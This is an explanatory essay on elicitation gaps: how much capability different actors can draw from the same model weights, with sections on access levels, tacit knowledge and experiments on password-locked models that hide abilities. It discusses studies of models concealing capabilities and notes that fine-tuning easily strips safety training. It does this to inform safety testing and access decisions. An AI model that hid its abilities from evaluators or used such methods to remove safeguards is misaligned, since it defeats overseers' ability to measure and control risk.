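# Whether different actors can extract the same capabilities from the same AI model

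## What it means to extract a capability from a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. But two organisations with the same file can get different results, because one trains the model further, writes better software around it, uses more computation on each task or knows more about how it behaves. The size and duration of these differences matter for decisions about who may hold the file, such as whether a company should publish it or how much it should spend on preventing its theft. They also matter for safety testing, because a developer testing a model before release wants to know what other people will be able to do with it, but must rely mostly on its own attempts.

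### From weights to a product

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The model processes a text through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, which produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them, over weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. This first, general stage of training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

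Developers then do post-training, which is all training after the base model. They may use supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model example answers and adjust its weights to make such answers more probable. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model make its own attempts, score them, and make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Fine-tuning more generally means further training existing weights on chosen examples or rewards, and outsiders who have the weights can do it too.

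A post-trained model still needs an agent program (also called a scaffold or harness), which is software that feeds it information, runs its tools and determines when it should stop. Someone must also decide how much inference compute (computation during use) to use. A model can reason briefly or at length, and can try a problem once or a hundred times. A company that offers a model to the public usually also filters its inputs and outputs.

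Each of these choices affects the test score, so a score reflects both the model and how someone used it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a computer security case in which Glazunov and Brand improved performance on a benchmark by up to twenty times through tools, written-out reasoning and similar techniques. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a capability claim that omits the method "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

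### Elicitation, the gap and the ceiling

Elicitation is any work that aims to get the best performance on a task out of a given model, whether by prompting, fine-tuning, tools or more computation. For a fixed set of tasks, S(M, a, t) is the best score that actor a gets from weights M by date t. Here a stands for the actor's staff, money, computers, knowledge and kind of access to M. The elicitation gap between actors a and b is S(M, a, t) − S(M, b, t). There can also be a gap between two methods used by the same actor. The ceiling of the weights, C(M), is the highest score that any feasible method could get from them.

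Nobody can observe C(M) directly, and every measured score is only a lower bound on it, since another method may do better. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) notes that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because a hard-to-find prompt may bring it out. The notation includes the date because people sometimes draw latent abilities out of a model long after its release, as *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation techniques, reports. S records the best score so far, so it can rise over time but never fall.

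In a hypothetical case, a developer solves 60 of 100 tasks with its own model. An outsider with the same weights solves 45 today and 58 a year from now.

Today's gap is 15 tasks. This difference is real if only these 100 tasks matter. If they are a random sample from a larger class of work, and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. The gap of 15 is then fairly good evidence of a difference across that larger class, but the later gap of 2 provides no evidence of one.

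Whether the gap closes depends on how much the developer has improved in the meantime. The outsider has almost reached the developer's old score, but if the developer has by then reached 70 with the same weights, the gap is 12, hardly smaller than before. A commercial competitor would care about that gap. Someone worried that the model becomes dangerous once a user can solve 55 of the tasks would care only that the outsider reached that level within the year.

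These numbers don't show whether anyone could exceed the developer's score. A score of 60 shows only that C(M) is at least 60. Two actors can score the same because both are using the model badly, and a third may later outscore them. This matters for safety testing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk once it is deployed. To provide that bound, the developer's own score today, perhaps with a margin added, must be at least as high as S(M, b, t) for every relevant outsider b and for as long as the model is in use.

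Developers handle this by trying to match their effort to that of the bad actors they worry about. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, aim for the score that a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and inference compute as a motivated bad actor would apply. They concede that there is always some way to raise the score further, and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework that likewise ties the resources for elicitation to those "available to actors in threat models". The reviewers gave the framework fairly good marks and asked for more detail on those resources. Specifying them is the hard part, because the developer has to estimate somebody else's S.

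### What each kind of access permits

An actor can have anything from a chat window to the complete file. The table sets out the usual steps between them.

| Access | What the actor can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Write prompts, use the tools that the company supplies, retry and pick the best answer | Change the weights or switch off the company's filters |
| Programming interface | Send requests from its own agent program, in bulk; sometimes adjust how the software picks words and see their probabilities | Change the weights |
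| Fine-tuning service | Train the model on its own examples, on the company's computers | Copy the weights, or use a training method that the service does not offer |
| The weights | Train by any method, inspect and alter the model's internal workings, run it without filters or usage limits | Recover what the file does not contain, such as the developer's agent program and training records |

Researchers often describe levels of access with three terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and see outputs, grey-box access also opens part of the model's inner workings, and white-box access opens all of them. Papers draw the boundaries differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists the ability to fine-tune under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,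 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, and requires the ability to redefine the training objective as well for white-box access. The 2024 paper also describes an arrangement in which an outsider can run any process on the model, including one that alters it, but cannot copy its weights.

Someone who has a model's weights, and owns or rents computers able to run it, can do everything that people with less access can do. They can compute the model's word probabilities, and anyone with those probabilities can do whatever a black-box user can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. But a person with stolen weights and only one laptop may well get less from a very large model than a subscriber to the chat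 service does.

The file also lacks a good deal that the developer has. The 2024 paper on audits uses the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a model was made and how its developer deploys it. Charnock and colleagues point out that it can be useful to know the design of the agent program, because that program can significantly change the performance of the same model. The developer also has tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and that no document fully conveys. Actors also differ in how much time they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week. The notation treats an evaluator with a week and a thief with a year as different actors, even when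 both want to know the same thing.

### Bringing out an ability and teaching a new one

S allows fine-tuning, and with unlimited training an actor could overwrite the weights altogether and make a different model. The ceiling would then no longer measure M's capabilities. "Feasible" therefore has to exclude such training, and it can do so only if there is a distinction between bringing out what the weights already hold and putting something new into them.

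Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish prompts that extract a capability from prompts that supply it. For example, asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is a fair test of whether it can translate, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt gives the model the ability being tested.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, attempt something similar for training. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. If the starting model gives answer y the probability p₀(y), and the answer earns reward R(y), then the best possible outcome of such training gives it the probability

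$$q(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where β sets how heavily drift is penalised and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies what was there before. Say a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1, so that every correct answer gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts would then be right about 96% of the time. A model that was right once in a billion attempts would be right about twice in 100,000, which for most purposes is still never.

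Training can make a model look as if it has learned something, with a dramatic gain on a benchmark, even when the ability was already within reach. If a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand tries, anyone who draws a thousand answers and can recognise a correct one has a 63% chance of finding one. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Training is elicitation if it reweights behaviours inside this set, and creation if it enlarges the set. The type of training does not determine which of these occurs. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify existing behaviours, while supervised examples from a stronger model may add behaviours that the weaker one would not have produced by itself.

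Which capabilities an actor can extract from a model depends on the actor's budget. If an answer turns up once in a million attempts, a laboratory that can generate ten million and check them automatically can find it, but a person typing into a chat window can't. Whether an ability is "in the weights" therefore depends partly on who is trying to extract it.

Test scores don't show whether fine-tuning drew out a capability the model already had or taught it a new one, because accuracy can rise with more examples in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes a way to estimate how much predictive information the weights took in during training. It takes the number of bits needed to encode the training data when the model must predict each part before learning from it, then subtracts the number needed to encode the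 same data with the finished model. Intuitively, a model that needed only a slight adjustment will have taken in little information.

Cost may be the more usable test for decisions about access. Shah and colleagues propose judging whether a developer has truly removed a dangerous ability by whether restoring it costs about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. By the same comparison, if an outsider can get an ability out of M for a small fraction of what it would cost to train it into a model that lacks it, then giving the outsider M provides most of the ability, whatever the training in between is called.

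### Ability and willingness

A model may also fail a task because its developer trained it to decline. Suppose that in the invented example the outsider used a chat interface and the model refused 12 of the 100 tasks. Up to 12 points of the 15-point gap would then come from refusals, and the rest from differences in skill. Outsiders who hold the weights can usually remove this part of the gap easily. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning easily strips out safeguards, and that much of the effect of harmlessness training lies in the first few words of a reply. To avoid refusals, evaluators sometimes ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without harmlessness training.

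A tester can see a refusal but may not notice a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. An ability is hidden from a particular party if that party does not know the prompt that brings it out. They cite Perez and colleagues, who found in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The models did not refuse, so a tester who happened to write that way would only have recorded a lower score. As Greenblatt and colleagues note, their definition of possession covers only prompting and leaves out what someone with the weights could easily elicit by fine-tuning. S(M, a, t) is wider and includes what fine-tuning could elicit whenever actor a has the access to fine-tune the model.

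Redwood Research similarly distinguishes skills from propensities, but admits it has no precise way to tell them apart. In practice, where to draw the line depends on what one wants to know. A company selling access to a model wants to know what the model will do for customers with the safeguards on, while someone deciding whether to release the weights has to assume that the safeguards will be removed.

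### Identical weights

Actors can be compared only if they start from the same M. Anything an actor then does to those weights counts as part of its method, even fine-tuning that changes them. In distillation, an actor trains a second model to imitate the first model's answers, so the score measures the second model and shows how well behaviour can be copied from outside. If an outsider fine-tunes M on answers from a stronger model, that is also distillation. The score still counts towards S(M, a, t) because the work began with M, but part of the ability may have come from the stronger model.

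Two actors who use a product with the same name may not be using the same weights. A company can replace the model behind a service without renaming the service, and a product can route requests to several models of different sizes. Someone who compares two customers of such a service, or the same customer at different times, may therefore be comparing different models.

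## Arguments for and against equal extraction

Every holder of a model's weights starts from the same file, but the developer also has its recipes, data and experienced staff. Whether other holders can get the same performance depends on how easily they can replace these things or do without them.

### The case for equality

The argument that competent holders will converge has three premises:

1. A model's abilities lie in its weights, and every holder has the same weights.
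2. Researchers publish the methods that bring those abilities out.
3. Trying out methods costs little compared with training the model.

Each competent holder can therefore keep trying methods until the score stops rising. Their scores all end up near the ceiling C(M), and so near each other.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Holders stop searching when they run out of ideas or patience, and they may stop at different scores, well below the ceiling. Published methods also help only if they include the ones that matter for the task, and a developer has a commercial reason to keep its best methods secret. The premises do support a weaker conclusion, that a competent holder will eventually reach any score that published methods can reach at an affordable price. That may be enough for someone worried about a fixed level of danger.

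### The case for a lasting gap

The opposing argument starts from what the file lacks:

1. Getting the best performance out of a model takes undisclosed post-training recipes, private data, training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), knowledge of how the model was made, a great deal of computation, and judgement that staff acquire by practice.
2. An outsider who has only the weights has less of these than the developer.
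3. The outsider can't make up the shortfall as fast as the developer moves ahead.

The developer therefore keeps getting higher scores from the same weights.

Most of the weight rests on the claim that outsiders can't catch up. An outsider doesn't need the developer's own recipe, only some recipe that works as well. How large the gap stays also depends on whether the developer is still improving. Suppose the developer's score on M rises by r points a year, and outsiders reach each of its scores L years after it did. The gap is then

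$$G = r \times L$$

A developer that gains 10 points a year and is 1.2 years ahead has a lead of 12 points. If it stops working on M, perhaps because its staff have moved to a newer model, its score stays the same and the outsiders match it 1.2 years later. A developer could therefore always lead on its newest model while outsiders eventually catch up on every older one. The formula assumes that outsiders only follow, but an outsider with a better idea or more knowledge of the task could overtake the developer.

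### Expressing a gap as training computation

Both arguments depend on how much post-training adds and what it costs. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated both for a range of methods, including fine-tuning, prompting, tools and agent programs. The original papers used different tests, so Davidson and colleagues converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the method.

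Suppose that a model trained with computation C scores p without the method and p* with it. Let C′ be the training computation that a model of the same family would need to score p* without the method. Then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

One of their conversions concerns Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Davidson and colleagues put the training computation at about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which gives

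$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 21$$

The reported gain of 20-fold is a lower bound, because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 rather than matching it. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. But the gain depended heavily on the task. For question answering the lower bound was only 7-fold, and for translation the tools brought no significant improvement.

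Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, although some methods made the model about a hundred times as expensive to run. These historical estimates come from other researchers' published results on models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single figure.

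The unit can also express the gap between two actors who hold the same weights. The gap is the ratio of the larger to the smaller estimated amount of training computation that a model without any such methods would need to match each actor's score. If matching the developer's score would take 20 times M's training computation and matching the outsider's would take 5 times, the gap is a factor of 4. This makes gaps on different tests roughly comparable. Many post-training methods help only with particular tasks, however, so a gap doesn't mean that the developer effectively has a better model for everything. The unit also can't be used for tasks that a bare model can't do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment.

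The survey partly supports both sides. Many outsiders could afford the methods, but the methods helped so much that an outsider who didn't know about them would have been far behind. The cost figures leave out staff time, and the Toolformer figure covers only one training run. An outsider who has to discover a method also pays for failed attempts.

### Four kinds of input

What the developer has and the file lacks can be sorted by what another actor must do to get it.

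| Input | Examples | How another actor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Training recipes, private data and environments, records of how the model was made | Through a leak, theft or publication, or by discovering an equivalent |
| Tacit | Judging which training run to try next, or noticing early that one is going wrong | By practice, or by working with people who have the skill |
| Costly | Computation, staff time, large sets of examples written by specialists | By paying for it |
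| Domain expertise | Knowing why a chemical synthesis tends to fail, or whether a proof is correct | By hiring specialists, or by training as one |

A secret can spread within minutes once it gets out, but nobody can predict when it will get out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of AI development, and points to the openness of AI research and its high staff turnover. It notes that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. People who change jobs may therefore legally take much of their know-how with them, even where the law protects a specific recipe. These examples show that secrets get out, but not how long a typical one lasts.

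An actor can get computation as soon as it has the money and a supplier. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, which a medium-sized company could pay. For some methods in their survey, fine-tuning cost less than 0.01% of the training cost, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000. If developers now put a larger share of their computation into post-training, an outsider would have to spend more than these percentages suggest to match them.

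Domain expertise takes years to acquire, but an actor can hire specialists within weeks or months if they are willing to help. It is also the input in which an outsider is most likely to surpass the developer. A pharmaceutical company may know better than any AI company which chemistry problems to train a model on and which of its answers are right. On such tasks, the outsider could elicit more capability from the model than the developer.

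Tacit knowledge moves with people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews research on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from firms that have it. Hiring one experienced person may take only a few months, but that person can teach only a limited number of others. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes experts' time as a key bottleneck, since novices pick up tacit knowledge by working with them. Neither paper estimates how fast tacit knowledge spreads in AI post-training. The best-known evidence on how slowly such knowledge can spread concerns lasers and nuclear weapons.

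### Copying a laser

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how it spread among physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build such a laser. He interviewed staff at all of them, and later at five laboratories in North America.

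Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

Researchers in laboratories with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy component on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) would keep the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

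Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Ordinary secrecy caused some of the difficulty. Competing laboratories admitted visitors and answered their questions but didn't volunteer information, so visitors who didn't know what to ask could miss the essential points. Someone who fails to copy a result may not be able to tell whether the other side is hiding something or doesn't know it either. The distinction matters for AI because a leak reveals what was secret but doesn't give the recipients practice. Teaching also burdened the teachers. One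 of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development work for a year.

Collins acknowledged that his case suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the equipment. He also did not claim that building the laser without contact was impossible. A British and a French laboratory each built a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians did, which suggests that capable groups can sometimes succeed independently.

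### Copying a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons design, a much larger undertaking. They concluded that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapons, even if it had the documents. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the article nearly unchanged.

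Their historical evidence includes two attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb in 1945. The Soviet team still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain took five years, even though it could draw on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Both teams struggled mainly with practical problems, such as casting the explosives and making them detonate evenly.

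MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models couldn't replace experienced judgement. Some of them may have wanted to argue against a ban on nuclear testing, but laboratory members who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. But every country's first test seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if tacit knowledge could pass only from person to person.

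A more serious weakness in the comparison with AI is that nearly all of these programmes had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, whereas someone who holds a model's weights starts with the most expensive part of the work done. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that they can't tell how long the design alone would have taken if the material had already been available.

The closest parallel in the history of nuclear weapons is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in September 1952. It could use the national stock of nuclear material, and its cleared staff could read the documents from Los Alamos. But its first two bombs failed in 1953, and it had no successful test until March 1955. Livermore deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so a faithful copy would probably have taken less than two and a half years.

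### Code that copies exactly, and models that teach

Unlike a circuit diagram, which can leave out the length of a wire, a training program must contain or look up every setting it uses. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves observe that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one. Much of the know-how that went into a developer's post-training can therefore leak. An outsider who obtains the training code and data along with the weights, and has enough computers, can repeat the post-training and should get nearly the same model without needing to understand why the recipe works.

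This objection to the tacit-knowledge argument is strong when the code and data have leaked too. It is weaker when the outsider has only the weights, because there is no recipe to copy. Exact copies also help less with a new task, because someone has to decide how to change the recipe.

Even complete code can depend on conventions that nobody wrote down. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent (a language model with software that lets it write and edit programs) that didn't know its project's unwritten conventions. The agent confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test. Such conventions often govern how separate parts of a program fit together, so reading one file may not reveal them. The paper presents a system that works out these conventions through development practice, records them alongside the code and supplies them to an agent whenever it edits the relevant part.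 If such systems work well, more tacit knowledge will be recorded in files that anyone can copy.

Outsiders can also get know-how from models, by asking one how to post-train another or having it do some of the work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) accepts that models absorb some tacit knowledge during general training, but predicts that what they still lack will hold them back on the most demanding tasks. This is a forecast, and the coding agent's failure is one case, so neither is strong evidence against the objection. Help from models narrows the gap most if everyone can use equally good ones, since a developer with a stronger, unreleased model would get more help than its competitors.

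### When a test team can stand in for attackers

A developer can test what attackers could do with its model by having a team of testers play the attackers. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. The team's best score is an upper bound on what the attackers could achieve only if the team is at least as capable as they are, which depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill.

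A developer can have an advantage over attackers who work alone. Redwood Research imagines the developer using a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the terrorists acting alone and be more skilled individually. When researchers publish a better way to fine-tune a model or a better agent program, the team can read about it as easily as the attackers can, so it stays ahead. But the team has to repeat its tests with the new methods, because its old scores may no longer give a valid upper bound on what the attackers could extract.

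A whole research community is much harder for testers to outmatch than a lone attacker. If 100 testers work for three months, they put in 25 person-years. If 10,000 people elsewhere each spend two weeks on the same open-weight model, they put in more than 380. Many of them will duplicate each other's work, but only one has to find a better method and publish it for the rest to build on. The community also has specialists in more fields than any test team, and it can keep working for years after the tests end. The developer's undisclosed recipes may keep its team ahead for a while, but not necessarily for as long as people use the model. Lone attackers can also use whatever the community publishes, so even the bound on what they can extract holds only until someone publishes a method that the testers missed.

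## Experiments on how much it takes to bring out a hidden capability

Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model's weights could produce, so a developer who tests the model can't tell how far short its score falls. Some experimenters solve this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They know the model's score when the ability isn't hidden, so they can measure how much of the ability a method recovers.

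### Locking a model with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. The training examples with the password had good answers, while those without it had answers from a much weaker model, which the trained model learned to imitate. They then tried to raise the model's score without using the password. The model can certainly reach the score it gets with the password, though it may be capable of a higher one.

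The main experiments covered four tasks, with models of about 7 billion weights.

| Task | Locked model | Result of fine-tuning on good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Close to the password score; 512 examples did little better than 4 |
| Mathematics (12,500 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Close to the password score; 512 examples did little better than 4 |
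| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code (3,726 cases) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Quick gains from a few examples, but well short of the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (15,439 questions) | Mistral-7B | Close to the password score, after a few hundred examples |

A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the tasks that call for a long answer. Each multiple-choice example carries much less information because its answer is only one letter.

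The examples had to be good, and the model had to be able to imitate them. The code explanations fell short, probably because the model couldn't reproduce the style of the reference answers. The locked model had learned to give a strong model's answers when it saw the password, and examples from that strong model brought its score very close to the target. Examples from the weaker Llama-7B raised the locked model above Llama-7B's own level but often left it far below its score with the password, and adding more of them didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this limitation weakens a safety test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

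The examples didn't have to cover the whole hidden ability. In mathematics, 512 examples from one branch or one level of difficulty unlocked the others just as well. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Examples from an area the experimenters had never locked were not very effective.

An actor without good examples may still recognise a good answer. The experimenters tested this case with expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts 640 problems, a program picks the 64 best answers, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at mathematics that there was hardly ever a correct solution to reward. A model locked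 into producing random text never improved. Training first on mediocre examples and then on rewards often reached a high score in fewer steps than training on rewards alone.

The experimenters also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work, even though they knew exactly what the model could do and had access to published descriptions of the algorithm. This suggests that the practical skill discussed in the previous section matters even in small experiments.

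### Tougher locks

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared three families of methods: prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. The experimenters tested them on password-locked models and on a more resistant kind made with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity in chosen situations, here whenever the password was missing.

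On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant models. So the advantage of having the weights rather than only a chat window depended on the task, and someone who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have concluded that access to the weights made no difference. Combining methods also tended to help.

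### How small a change is enough

Another way to measure the effort is to limit how many of the model's weights training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) compares this limited training with fine-tuning all the weights. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights produced up to half of the score improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands produced 95% of it. The pattern held across several kinds of task, model families and model sizes.

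The paper fits the results with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: it rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. With the number of trained weights n on a logarithmic scale, such a curve gives the recovered share as

$$R(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n_{1/2}/n)^{s}}$$

where n₁/₂ is the number of weights that recovers half the gap and s sets how steep the curve is. As an illustration, take a curve that passes through 50% at 100 weights and 95% at 10,000, which makes s about 0.64. It gives 19% at 10 weights, 81% at 1,000 and 99% at 100,000. Going from 10 weights to 100 therefore gains about 31 percentage points, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 gains only 4.

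Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. They fixed a few directions in advance and trained only the distance that the model should move in each. If W is a block of weights and D₁ to Dᵤ are the fixed directions, the new weights are

$$W' = W + v_1 D_1 + v_2 D_2 + \dots + v_u D_u$$

and training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many blocks can share. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it relevant. A written solution contains far more, and the model can't tell which parts matter.

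Some of that 15-point gain may not reflect better arithmetic. In a second experiment, the same untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K, 12 points higher than in the first, but Morris and colleagues took that baseline from another group's work. Different test conditions could easily explain the gap, and training may partly have taught the model to cope with the less favourable conditions of the first experiment. The harder tests in the second experiment are more convincing evidence. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196. Training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%, so training 196 numbers produced 87% of the gain from full training. Llama models needed more trained numbers than Qwen models to do as well on GSM8K, perhaps because Qwen's original training included similar problems.

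A change this small is easy to share. Ten thousand numbers at two bytes each make a 20-kilobyte file, which anyone could post on a forum for others who have the same weights. But the size of the change doesn't show how much training it took to find. For each size they tested, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and averaged three runs at each, for a total of 21 runs.

*Bits That Count* uses the measure of absorbed information described earlier to compare eliciting an ability with teaching one, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from one example could unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which introduced the measure, concludes that people with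 limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, but that having to teach a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In the locking experiments, reinforcement learning could only build on correct answers that the model already gave sometimes. Researchers disagree about whether this is true in general. If it is, an outsider who lacks a developer's training recipe could find the same answers by asking the model more times without the reinforcement learning.

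The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually seem unable to solve it if tested once, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

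The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it on an average success rate can give the wrong result. Suppose a model averages 2% over a test because it solves half the problems 4% of the time and can't solve the rest at all. With 100 attempts at each problem, it will solve about 49% of the test, while applying the formula to the 2% average would give 87%. More attempts can't take it past 50%.

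*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

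Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The starting model got 25 of these problems right, and on 24 of them at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

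They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. With every algorithm, the trained model's single-attempt score remained more than 40 points below the starting model's score with 256 attempts. The best and worst algorithms were about 1.3 points apart on the main test. A developer with a secret algorithm of this kind would have gained very little from it, though the comparison leaves out secret data and training environments.

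Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions in *The Invisible Leash?*, because the total solved can stay the same while the solved questions change. After long reinforcement learning, one model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved within the allowed attempts, but no longer solved 175 that the starting model did. Both solved 2,388. Luck alone should produce some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers.

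Most of the benefit of training came from greater reliability. On a hard type of puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the trained model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On another type, about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

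Other experiments found that training produced new abilities. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025; RLVR stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards") trained a model to find its way through mazes shown as pictures. The starting model solved none of the harder mazes, even with 512 attempts at each. The trained model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns and could follow paths of about six steps instead of two. For a single maze, 512 failures are weak evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average would fail all 512 about 60% of the time. Such a low success rate is much less likely to explain failure on every maze in a set.

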